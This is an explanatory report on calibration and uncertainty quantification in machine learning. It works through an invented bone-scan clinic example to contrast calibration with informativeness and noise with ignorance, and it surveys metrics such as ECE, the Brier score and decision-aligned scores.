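# Calibration and uncertainty quantification: why a model can be well calibrated yet uninformative, and informative yet miscalibrated

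## Calibration, informativeness and the two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how uncertain a prediction is. In its simplest form, a model outputs the probability of an event, a number between 0 and 1, instead of a yes-or-no label. Weather services have published such probabilities for decades, and machine-learning models now produce them for medical scans and loan defaults.

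Calibration, a common test of predicted probabilities, is the match between those probabilities and observed frequencies. If it rains on 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, and the same holds for every other forecast value, the forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated model may still give the same probability to cases with very different prospects. The probability alone also does not show whether the uncertainty comes from chance in the world or from the model's lack of knowledge.

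### A clinic and three models

Suppose a clinic wants to predict from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast, the running example in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024). The numbers here are invented. The clinic has 1,000 scans. For 500 of them, type P, the chance of needing a cast is 0.9, and for the other 500, type Q, it is 0.1. On average, 450 type P patients and 50 type Q patients will need a cast, for a total of 500. The two types look different in the scans, so a good enough model could tell them apart.

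The clinic has three models to choose from.

| | True chance of a cast | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type P (500 scans) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Type Q (500 scans) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

### Calibration

Write Y = 1 if the patient turns out to need a cast and Y = 0 if not. A model is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | prediction = p) = p

for every value p that it gives. In words: collect all the cases with prediction p, and the event happens in a fraction p of them. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, has the example of a forecaster who assigns 30 percent to many events, of which 30 percent occur in the long run.

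Model A passes because it gives all 1,000 scans a probability of 0.5, and 500 of them lead to a cast. Model B also passes, with casts for 450 of its 500 scans at 0.9 and 50 of its 500 at 0.1. Model C fails at both of its values because the frequency is 0.9 where it gives 0.99, and 0.1 where it gives 0.7. Researchers call a model overconfident when the frequency falls below the stated probability, as it does here. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word because it describes a group of predictions, not a single bad call.

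Model A passes even though its prediction is 0.4 away from the true chance on every scan, because the formula conditions only on the prediction. Among the scans at 0.5, half have a true chance of 0.9 and half a true chance of 0.1. The errors cancel in the average, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

A stricter definition would call a model calibrated only if it gives the right probability for each scan. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an explainer from a machine-learning conference, says researchers don't use this definition because they usually can't check it in practice. A tester would have to observe the same case many times, like replaying one day repeatedly to see how often it rains.

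### Informativeness

Informativeness is how much a model's predictions vary with the true chances of individual cases. Model A's predictions do not vary at all, so a doctor who already knows that half the clinic's patients need a cast learns nothing from them. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, made the same point about a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. This forecaster is well calibrated but "clearly useless" to anyone who knows that frequency.

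Model C separates the two types of scan as well as model B does. When C outputs 0.7, the real chance is only one in ten, so the number is a bad one to act on directly. But a doctor who had followed up enough patients could learn that 0.7 from this model means "probably fine" and 0.99 means "probably needs a cast".

A model's predictions can vary widely and still carry no information. Suppose a model tosses a coin for each scan and gives 0.9 on heads and 0.1 on tails. Its predictions spread as widely as model B's, but about half the scans in each group will lead to a cast. Well-calibrated forecasters avoid this problem because their higher predictions must go with higher frequencies. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, could therefore hold that the best well-calibrated experts are the ones whose predictions vary most. There is little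 point in consulting an expert whose answer one can guess in advance. DeGroot's scale runs from a forecaster who repeats back what the listener already believed to a perfect one, who gives only 0 and 1 and is always right. Model B lies somewhere between, and no model that gets only these scans can rank higher.

A model can easily lose either calibration or informativeness while keeping the other. DeGroot and Fienberg note that the average of two well-calibrated forecasters need not be well calibrated. For example, averaging models A and B gives 0.7 for type P and 0.3 for type Q, where the frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged model still separates the scans well, but both its probabilities are wrong.

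### Noise and ignorance

Calibration and informativeness both concern the relation between predictions and outcomes. The two kinds of uncertainty differ in where the doubt in a prediction comes from. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference by comparing a guess about whether a coin will land heads or tails with a guess about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be equally unsure about both, but can look up only the second answer in a dictionary.

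Aleatoric uncertainty, or "noise", is the randomness that remains given the inputs the model receives, as in the coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty, or "ignorance", comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as in the Swahili question, and more data or a better model could reduce it. In the scan example, each scan has some true probability of a cast given what the image shows. Noise is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew that probability exactly. Ignorance concerns the difference between the true probabilities and the model's estimate of them, which *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes as a "gap".

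All of model B's uncertainty comes from noise. Its probabilities are exactly the true ones, but a doctor who turned them into yes-or-no answers would still be wrong about 100 times in 1,000: 50 type P patients who need no cast and 50 type Q patients who do. Model A's uncertainty comes partly from the same noise and partly from the model's failure to detect a difference in the image. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide this second part further, according to whether the learner had too little data or used a family of models that does not contain the right answer.

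Noise, though usually called "irreducible", can shrink when the clinic measures more. If the clinic starts taking a second X-ray from another angle, and the new image shows which of the type P bones will heal without a cast, a model can learn to remove doubt that previously counted as noise. *JUCAL* (2026), which deals with calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, makes this point about measuring additional features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so noise goes down while ignorance goes up. Both quantities therefore depend on what the clinic measures and what kind of model it fits, as well as on the patient.

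### Second-order predictions

A single probability cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote Kull and Flach's example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or may give 20 percent as a best estimate but be very uncertain about it because data are scarce. If the forecaster published only the probability, readers could not tell how certain the forecaster was of it.

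A second-order prediction is a distribution over possible probabilities, whereas an ordinary prediction is a single probability. For a scan in the clinic, one second-order model might put half its weight on "the chance is 0.9" and half on "the chance is 0.1", while another could put all its weight on "the chance is 0.5". Both average to 0.5, so they give the same ordinary prediction, and Ahdritz and colleagues stress that ordinary calibration does not distinguish them.

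Two common types of method produce such distributions. Bayesian methods keep a range of candidate models, weight each by how well it fits the data and the prior assumptions, and let each make its own prediction. Ensemble methods, a cruder version of the same idea, train a handful of models separately and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty due to limited knowledge. With either method, a separate test is needed to check whether the spread of predictions corresponds to anything real.

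### One activity, several meanings of "calibration"

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty quantification as the process of estimating uncertainty. It calls the output, such as a probability or an interval, the quantified uncertainty, and treats how well that output reflects the truth as a further question. Under these definitions, calibration is one property of the output, so a team does not have to choose between calibration and uncertainty quantification. The contrast is instead between two objectives a team may have for the same output, making the probabilities match the frequencies and making them separate the cases.

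A method can improve one of these objectives at the expense of the other. ICLR Blogposts mentions label smoothing, which replaces 0-or-1 training targets with values in between. It can improve calibration while making the model's confidence less useful for identifying which of its answers are wrong.

The literature uses the word "calibration" in several ways. Wibbeke and colleagues, who study models that predict quantities such as temperature, use it to mean both accurate predictions and correct uncertainty estimates. They complain that many authors also use it for the process of correcting a model's probabilities. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* extends the term to outputs that are sets of candidate distributions.

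Much work on neural networks defines calibration more narrowly, considering only whether the model's top answer is correct. Top answers given with 80 percent confidence, for example, must be right 80 percent of the time. ICLR Blogposts calls this confidence calibration. For a classifier with ten classes, it ignores the probabilities of the other nine.

From here on, "calibration" means only the property in the formula above, not accuracy. "Recalibration" means adjusting a trained model's probabilities using labelled data.

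### Where the terms come from

Meteorologists drew the first distinction early, because they issue probabilities every day and soon find out what happened. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, split that score into three terms. "Reliability" corresponds to calibration, and "resolution" to what this report calls informativeness. The third term, confusingly named "uncertainty", measures how hard the events themselves are to predict and is the same for every forecaster who faces them. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, describes the split as a standard method in forecast verification.

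The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg made this idea more precise by defining when one well-calibrated forecaster is better than another, whatever the forecasts are used for. They called forecaster 1 at least as refined as forecaster 2 if someone who had only forecaster 1's predictions could, by adding some randomness, imitate forecaster 2's and still be calibrated. In the clinic, anyone can turn model B's output into model A's by replacing every number with 0.5. The reverse is impossible because A's output contains no information about the scan's type, so B is more refined. Some forecasters can't be ranked this way, since each may pick up something that the other misses. The comparison doesn't apply to model C, because C is not calibrated.

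The distinction between noise and ignorance has a separate origin, in the analysis of rare disasters. An engineer who assesses an underground store for nuclear waste faces both random events and numbers that nobody knows precisely. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes a safety study of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in the United States that separated possible disruptions over a 10,000-year regulatory period from poorly known inputs to the calculation. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) later gave the distinction a pragmatic reading, in which uncertainty counts as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and as aleatory (the engineers' spelling) if not.

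How much uncertainty counts as noise and how much as ignorance depends partly on how the analyst models the problem. National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel's review of a method for assessing earthquake hazard, observed that an analyst can treat earthquakes as striking at random over a region or as coming from particular faults whose positions are unknown. Switching from the first model to the second hardly changes the total uncertainty but greatly increases the share that counts as ignorance. The panel also gave the example of a coin that has landed but is still covered. Uncertainty about the result was all noise before the coin landed and is all ignorance afterward, yet no sensible person would change a bet. The distinction matters once the person can uncover the coin and look, and most practical interest in it comes from similar situations, where someone can gather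 more data or pass the case to an expert.

Machine learning adopted the two vocabularies at different times. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) credits Senge and colleagues with bringing the aleatoric-epistemic split into the field in 2014, and Kendall and Gal with separating the two in neural networks for computer vision in 2017. Calibration had arrived earlier, as a supplement to measures of how well a model separates cases. According to ICLR Blogposts, the emphasis shifted with the influential paper *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo and colleagues, 2017), which tied calibration to safety and to decisions about single cases, such as handing a patient over to a human doctor. Many later papers repeated this motivation without mentioning that such decisions depend on informativeness.

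*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" (noise) and "epistemic" (ignorance) for more than two quantities, and that this leads to incoherent discussions. The criticism seems fair, and it is a reason to state what each estimate of "epistemic uncertainty" is supposed to measure.

### Four kinds of model

Calibration and informativeness can each be present without the other, so there are four combinations. The coin-tossing model fills the last cell.

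| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated** | Model B: 0.9 for type P, 0.1 for type Q | Model A: 0.5 for every scan |
| **Miscalibrated** | Model C: 0.99 for type P, 0.7 for type Q | 0.9 or 0.1 by coin toss, whatever the scan |

Calibration and informativeness both come in degrees, so real models fall between the table's cells. The table also doesn't show whether a model's uncertainty comes from noise or ignorance. If every scan at another clinic really had a 0.5 chance of a cast, a model that always predicted 0.5 would be in the same cell as model A, but no amount of data or better modelling could improve on it.

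## Starting from the decision the model has to support

The properties the clinic should test depend on how it wants to use the predictions. To decide whether to use a model, it needs a good estimate of the model's average performance, which calibration can supply. To decide which scans a doctor should read, it needs the model to rank them by how doubtful they are. To choose which scans to label next, it needs an estimate of the model's ignorance, separate from the noise in the data. To spot a scan unlike anything in the training data, it needs to check the scan itself, because the predicted probability of a cast doesn't show whether the scan is unfamiliar.

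### Whether to deploy the model at all

Suppose the clinic answers "yes" whenever the probability of a cast is above 0.5, and wants to know how many answers will be wrong. ICLR Blogposts shows why a calibrated model lets the clinic estimate this without following up patients to count the errors.

Let L(y, p) be the loss when the model predicts p and the outcome is y. Among all cases with prediction p, the average loss is

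L(1, p) × P(Y = 1 | prediction = p) + L(0, p) × P(Y = 0 | prediction = p).

If the model is calibrated, the two probabilities are p and 1 − p, and the expression becomes

L(1, p) × p + L(0, p) × (1 − p).

The clinic can compute this number for each new scan from the prediction alone, without knowing the outcome, and its average over many scans estimates the average loss.

If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, model B has an expected loss of 0.1 on every scan, or 100 errors in 1,000 scans. Model A has an expected loss of 0.5 whichever way it answers, or 500 errors. Both figures are correct, so the clinic can reject model A without following up any patients. Model C answers "yes" to every scan, and its probabilities imply 0.01 × 500 + 0.3 × 500 = 155 errors, but it actually makes 500.

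ICLR Blogposts applies the same reasoning to a bank that lends to applicants whose predicted probability of default is below a cut-off. With a calibrated model, the bank can choose a nearly optimal cut-off before it has any data on defaults. If the model overstates the risk, the bank turns away profitable customers, and if the model understates it, the bank lends too much. If a calibrated model cannot separate good borrowers from bad ones, the bank will make no money, as the model correctly predicts.

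The method removes the need for labels only at the time of use. Someone must already have checked the calibration on labelled cases that resemble the new ones. According to ICLR Blogposts, keeping a model calibrated when the cases in use differ from those in testing (distribution shift) is an open problem.

None of this holds for a single scan. Calibration only means that a prediction matches the average chance among the scans that receive it, and the best decision for a patient depends on that patient's own chance. A doctor who relied on model A would know the exact error rate to expect but would still be wrong half the time.

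### Which cases to pass to a human

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty is low and passes the other cases on. ICLR Blogposts gives the example of an image classifier that is right 50 percent of the time. A separate confidence model estimates the probability that each answer is correct. Only the confidence model changes during the example.

| Confidence given to the two halves of the images | Calibrated? | Images accepted | Accuracy of accepted images |
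|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes | No threshold separates them | 50% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Yes | Above 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Yes | Above 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | No | Above 0.8 | 80% |

Three of the four models are perfectly calibrated, yet the accuracy of the accepted images ranges from 50 to 80 percent. The overconfident model in the last row splits the images exactly as the 0.8/0.2 model does, so it performs equally well once someone finds the right threshold.

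Finding that threshold takes labelled data. A team that wanted 80 percent accuracy and trusted the overconfident model would accept every image, because the average stated confidence is 0.8, and would get only 50 percent accuracy. With a labelled validation set, the team could measure the accuracy above each possible threshold and choose 0.8. Labels can therefore replace calibration here, but not discrimination, which is the ability of a score to rank cases where the event happens above cases where it does not. The constant 0.5 ranks all cases equally, so no number of labels would make it useful.

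*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a model falls short of an ideal selector that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If a classifier is right half the time, the ideal selector could accept half the images and be right on all of them. The 0.8/0.2 model falls 20 points short of that accuracy, and the 0.6/0.4 model falls 40 points short. Part of such a gap may come from noise, which no selector could remove. The rest can come from an overly simple model, a bad ordering of the cases, a small test set, imperfect training, or distribution shift.

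Recalibration mostly keeps cases in the same order, and when the order doesn't change, a team that accepts the top half of cases will accept the same half as before. The most widely used method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With several classes this can reorder a few cases, but the benefit is small. Rabanser and Papernot tried it with three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. It consistently reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over bins of similar predictions, but it left the gap to the ideal selector largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap to the ideal selector most, because averaging does change the order. Some recalibration methods can make the selection worse. Histogram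 binning, for example, gives all the cases in a bin the same probability, so the choice among them becomes random.

These results bear on Guo and colleagues' argument that networks need calibrated confidence so that they can pass patients to a doctor when the diagnosis is uncertain. Their other example was a self-driving car that should rely on other sensors when its detection network is unsure. ICLR Blogposts objects that both examples require lower confidence on the particular cases the network gets wrong, which calibration doesn't guarantee. The criticism is fair, although calibrated confidence would at least let a hospital choose its referral threshold without labels.

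A later calibration paper quoted in ICLR Blogposts describes a patient with a 40 percent risk of cancer whom a model declares healthy with 98 percent confidence. A perfectly calibrated model could still do this if the other patients in the 98 percent group had a low enough risk. ICLR Blogposts traces the confusion partly to a change in what researchers were predicting. Earlier work mostly dealt with two outcomes, and researchers routinely measured discrimination. When they began predicting whether the classifier's top answer was correct, the standard measure became accuracy, which does not show whether the classifier's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

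### Where to collect more data, and which inputs are new

A clinic with money to label more scans should spend it where more data could reduce the model's errors. Of the 500 errors expected from model A, 100 would remain with the best possible model, so better data or a better model could remove up to 400. Neither could remove any of model B's expected errors. If there were also a third type of scan with a true chance of 0.5, model A would give it the same 0.5 as all the others. A clinic that labelled the scans with predictions nearest 0.5 would then spend part of its budget on scans where more labels would not reduce errors.

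*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's expected loss into three parts. Calibration loss comes from probabilities that don't match the frequencies, and grouping loss comes from giving the same prediction to cases with different true chances. The remainder is noise. Calibration loss and grouping loss together make up the ignorance, and their size indicates whether the model can improve. Recalibration removes only calibration loss, so where grouping loss dominates, the team needs a more resource-intensive remedy, such as further training. In experiments on language tasks, estimates of the two losses identified the cases where that training was worthwhile.

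Unfamiliar inputs are a harder problem, because a model can be confident about them. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue images for cancer detection from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the shift from the training data grew, accuracy on the accepted cases fell further below the ideal, and deferring the low-confidence cases no longer left the model with the easy ones. They conclude that users need either a confidence ranking that stays reliable under shift or a separate method for detecting the shift. If the clinic began to treat children, model B might still give many of them 0.9, and its record on adults would not show whether that score was reliable. Even among tasks that depend on measuring what a model doesn't know, the score that works best for one may not work for another.

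### Ranking models by the decisions they lead to

People who build benchmarks often have to compare models before anyone knows what the models will be used for. They use general scores such as ECE, the Brier score or the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) ask when ranking models by such a score also ranks them by usefulness.

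Their simplest case is a choice between acting and not acting, such as treating a patient or not. Let c be the loss from a false alarm and 1 − c the loss from a miss, scaled so that they add up to 1. The best rule is to act whenever the predicted probability is above c. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, c is 0.1. Different users have different values of c, which gives a family of decisions.

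A score is decision-aligned with this family if some set of weights π(c) on the possible costs makes the following true for every set of predictions:

h(score) = ∫ (average cost of the decisions at c) × π(c) dc,

where h is a strictly increasing function that may depend on the outcomes. In words, the score puts any two models in the same order as their weighted average cost, and gives them a tie only if those costs are equal.

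The clinic example suggests why ECE fails, since models A and B both have an ECE of zero but B leads to better decisions for every c between 0.1 and 0.9. Schneider and colleagues' proof is more general. It rests on the fact that costs add up patient by patient, so whether changing one patient's prediction helps or hurts can't depend on what the model predicted for someone else. With ECE it can depend on that, so no choice of weights can reproduce ECE. Suppose a bin from 0.4 to 0.6 holds two patients, one of whom turns out to need treatment, so the frequency is 0.5. Now suppose the first patient's prediction rises from 0.45 to 0.55. If the second patient's prediction is 0.45, the bin's average moves from 0.45 to 0.5 and ECE improves. If the second patient's is 0.55, the average moves from 0.5 to 0.55 and ECE gets worse.

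Log loss, the Brier score and accuracy are all decision-aligned for yes-or-no decisions, but each assumes something different about how much each kind of error matters. Earlier statisticians worked out these assumptions.

| Score | Weight on cost c | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) | Extreme costs matter most, without limit |
| Brier score | 2 for every c | All costs matter equally |
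| Accuracy | Everything on c = 0.5 | Misses and false alarms are equally bad |

The Brier score's weight of 2 is easy to check. If the event happens and the prediction was p, the model misses it for every c from p upward, with a loss of 1 − c each time. Multiplying that loss by 2 and integrating from p to 1 gives (1 − p)², the Brier penalty.

Schneider and colleagues call all three sets of weights "pathological". That seems right for log loss, which gives the most weight to situations where one kind of error does almost no harm and a user could always act, or never act, without consulting a model. It seems harsh for the Brier score, since equal weights are reasonable for someone who doesn't know how much harm each kind of error does. They also found that none of the usual scores was decision-aligned without extra assumptions for two other tasks: picking the few best cases from a large pool,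 and abstaining when a forecast of a quantity is too uncertain.

They instead choose the weights openly and use the resulting average loss as the score, which they call a prior-weighted utility. For yes-or-no decisions they put most of the weight on small values of c, with a peak at 0.1, because a miss is often much worse than a false alarm. Every such score is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability.

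They then tested how well each score's ranking of ten models matched the ranking by actual decision costs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 when they agree on half of all pairs. For yes-or-no decisions on five datasets, median agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 for their own score, 0.50 to 0.69 for log loss, 0.45 to 0.72 for the Brier score, and 0.16 to 0.61 for ECE. Their score had an advantage because the test costs came from the same weights as the score, but it remained among the best after they moved the peak of those costs from 0.1 to 0.9. When the task was to pick a few cases from a pool, agreement was only −0.11 to 0.24 on three of the five datasets, even for the score designed for that task.

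The case studies are a better test because they used real payoffs. In one, a wind farm sells electricity a day ahead, pays a penalty if its output differs from its bid, and does better not to bid when the forecast is too uncertain. The models were trained on Belgian data for June to November 2024 and made forecasts for December. ECE here compares the stated coverage of prediction intervals with how often the intervals contained the outcome.

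| Score | Median agreement with payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Prior-weighted utility (two versions) | 0.16 and 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 and −0.11 to 0.42 |

An agreement of −0.24 means that ECE ranked only about 38 percent of model pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. At 0.16, the new scores ranked about 58 percent correctly. Schneider and colleagues say their scores have the most stable positive agreement, but the ranges for both include negative values, and the data cover one month at one wind farm. These results are stronger evidence against relying on ECE than for using the replacements. In the other two studies, a prior-weighted score agreed best with the payoff from approving credit and second best with the payoff from peer-to-peer lending.

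### Calibration measures that limit the harm

Other researchers have kept calibration as the goal but changed how they measure it, so that a small error guarantees a small loss for anyone who acts on the predictions. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) starts with a forecaster who gives a 40 percent chance of rain on half the days and 60 percent on the other half. It rains on 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second, so the ECE is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50 percent would make the same choices with the corrected forecasts, so they lose nothing from the miscalibration.

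Hu and Wu therefore define the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) as the most that any user could gain if someone calibrated the predictions first. The maximum covers all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

For the rain forecaster, this puts the worst-case loss between 0.04 and 0.4. ECE therefore bounds the harm from miscalibration but often overstates it.

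A guarantee of this kind is useful only if someone can estimate the measure from data. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, note that ECE gives guarantees about decisions but that nobody can estimate it in many practical settings. CDL has the same problem. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show this with a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample, each exact value appears only once, so the best prediction in hindsight is always the outcome itself, 0 or 1. The measured CDL is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample, although the true value is zero.

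Rossellini and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure that checks calibration over intervals of predictions. Bairaktari and colleagues object that its full guarantee covers only corrections that keep the predictions in the same order. Their own measure, soft-binned CDL, rounds the predictions to a grid and requires the user to round them in the same way before acting. A user who does this loses at most four times the measured value, whatever the decision. The estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many cases, compared with eight times as many for a binned version of ECE. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes rankECE, which also combines reliable estimation with guarantees for decisions.

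Schneider and colleagues reply that guarantees of this kind can't rank models, because the difference in usefulness between two models may be smaller than the margin in the guarantee. A more basic limit is that these measures cover only the harm from taking the probabilities at face value, and a calibrated model can do harm in another way. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split regret, the expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor on the same inputs, into one part due to miscalibration and another due to grouping. They note that much of the literature studies only the miscalibration part.

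If misses and false alarms are equally bad for the clinic, models A and C each lead to 500 errors, compared with 100 for the best possible model. Model C's 400 extra errors all come from miscalibration. The clinic could remove them by recalibrating the model or by answering "yes" only above 0.8, but either remedy requires some labelled scans to find the right correction. Model A's 400 extra errors all come from grouping, and neither remedy would remove any of them. CDL is above zero for model C and exactly zero for model A.

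## Testing calibration, and what a pass does not show

A clinic can rely on a model's probabilities only after someone has tested their calibration. The test requires labelled cases that were not used in training, because a model can fit noise in its training data and look better calibrated there than on new patients. A clinic that also recalibrates its model needs two separate sets of such cases, one to fit the correction and one to test the result.

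### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The tester sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, and compares the mean prediction in each bin with the fraction of cases in that bin where the event happened. A reliability diagram plots these fractions against the mean predictions. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the predicted probabilities are too high.

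*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) reproduces diagrams from FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecast elections and sports. Of the 107,962 events that the site gave a chance of about 10 percent, 9 percent happened. Pundits can be much less well calibrated. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on experts who gave rosy scenarios a 65 percent chance when 15 percent came true, and on pessimists who gave bleak scenarios a 70 percent chance when 12 percent came true.

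Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. In the binned form that Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, uses for yes-or-no outcomes, it is

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |f_m − p_m|.

The sum runs over the bins. N is the total number of cases, n_m the number in bin m, f_m the frequency of the event in that bin, and p_m the mean prediction in that bin. As an invented example, suppose the clinic tests a new model on 200 labelled scans and gets these results.

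| Bin | Scans | Mean prediction | Casts | Frequency | Gap | Gap × share of scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 80 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 40 | 0.30 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.07. The rows are more useful than the total because they show that the model's probabilities are too extreme at both ends. The observed frequencies are above the predictions at the low end and below them at the high end.

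Much of that 0.07 could be chance. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, a bin of 20 or 40 scans will rarely contain exactly the expected number of casts, and because ECE adds up absolute gaps, those above and below the expected number don't cancel. Chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.05 with bins of this size, and about 0.005 with 20,000 scans. A tester can estimate this average by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the model's own probabilities and averaging the resulting ECEs.

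The top bin is the best evidence that this model is miscalibrated. If the model were calibrated, the clinic would have seen about 36 casts there, but it saw 30, a shortfall of roughly three standard errors. The gap of 0.10 in the bin below is weak evidence because it is only about one standard error.

### Choosing the bins

Using too many bins can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 scans slightly different predictions, all close to 0.5. Its expected ECE is about 0.04 with ten bins of 100 scans each, about 0.12 with 100 bins, and 0.5 with one scan per bin.

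With too few bins, a miscalibrated model can look well calibrated, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds 100 scans with a prediction of 0.62 and an observed frequency of 0.72, and 100 scans with a prediction of 0.78 and an observed frequency of 0.68. The mean prediction and the overall frequency are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction differs from its observed frequency by 0.10. Foster and Hart prove that grouping predictions never gives a larger error than treating each distinct value separately.

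Bairaktari and colleagues work out how to balance the two problems. With m bins and T cases, the rounding error is of order 1/m and the sampling error is of order √(m/T). These are equal when m is about the cube root of T, which suggests roughly 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 20 for 8,000. The rule describes only how the number of bins should grow with the number of cases, so it gives no reason to prefer 10 bins to 8 or 15. Hoarau's proof that the binned ECE converges to the true calibration error is consistent with this, because in it the number of cases goes to infinity before the number of bins does. The proof also assumes that the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction.

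Testers must also decide where the bins begin and end. Many neural networks assign most of their predictions a confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins elsewhere are nearly empty. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid this, but they may be very wide where predictions are sparse. The choice of bins can change the result a lot. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested an image classifier after temperature scaling and got an ECE of 0.026 with ordinary bins, but 0.055 for the same predictions with a variant that uses adaptive bins.

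Another flaw is that ECE can jump when the predictions hardly change. Model A gives 0.5 to every scan and has an ECE of zero. Suppose it instead gives 0.501 to type P scans and 0.499 to type Q scans. With ten equal bins, the edge at 0.5 separates the two types, whose frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, and the ECE rises to 0.399. With five equal bins, both types stay in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 and the ECE is still zero. The change has, if anything, improved the model, since a doctor can now tell the two types apart.

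Smoother measures avoid the jump by letting each prediction count partly toward several neighbouring bins, with weights that change gradually. Foster and Hart's "continuous calibration" does this, and Hoarau draws a smooth curve instead of separate points. The tester still has to choose how widely to smooth, which involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of bins. The soft-binned measure of Bairaktari and colleagues also avoids the jump. A tester can also report a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which changes smoothly and needs no bins. But it also measures things other than calibration, so a bad score doesn't by itself mean that the probabilities are miscalibrated.

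### More than two outcomes

For a classifier with many classes, full calibration requires that among all cases given the same list of probabilities, each class occurs at its listed rate. Testers can seldom check this directly, because even ten classes with probabilities rounded to tenths allow 92,378 possible lists, most of which would never appear twice in a test set. Researchers therefore usually test confidence calibration, which covers only the probability of the top answer. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for errors derived from a large family of proper scores, the confidence calibration error is never larger than the full calibration error, so it may understate how miscalibrated the classifier is.

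They also found a trivial way to win on this measure. The method leaves the classifier's answers unchanged and gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the classifier's accuracy on a separate labelled set. They compared it with established methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 10,000 images for recalibration and 40,000 for testing.

| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
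|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | Infinite | 0.272 |
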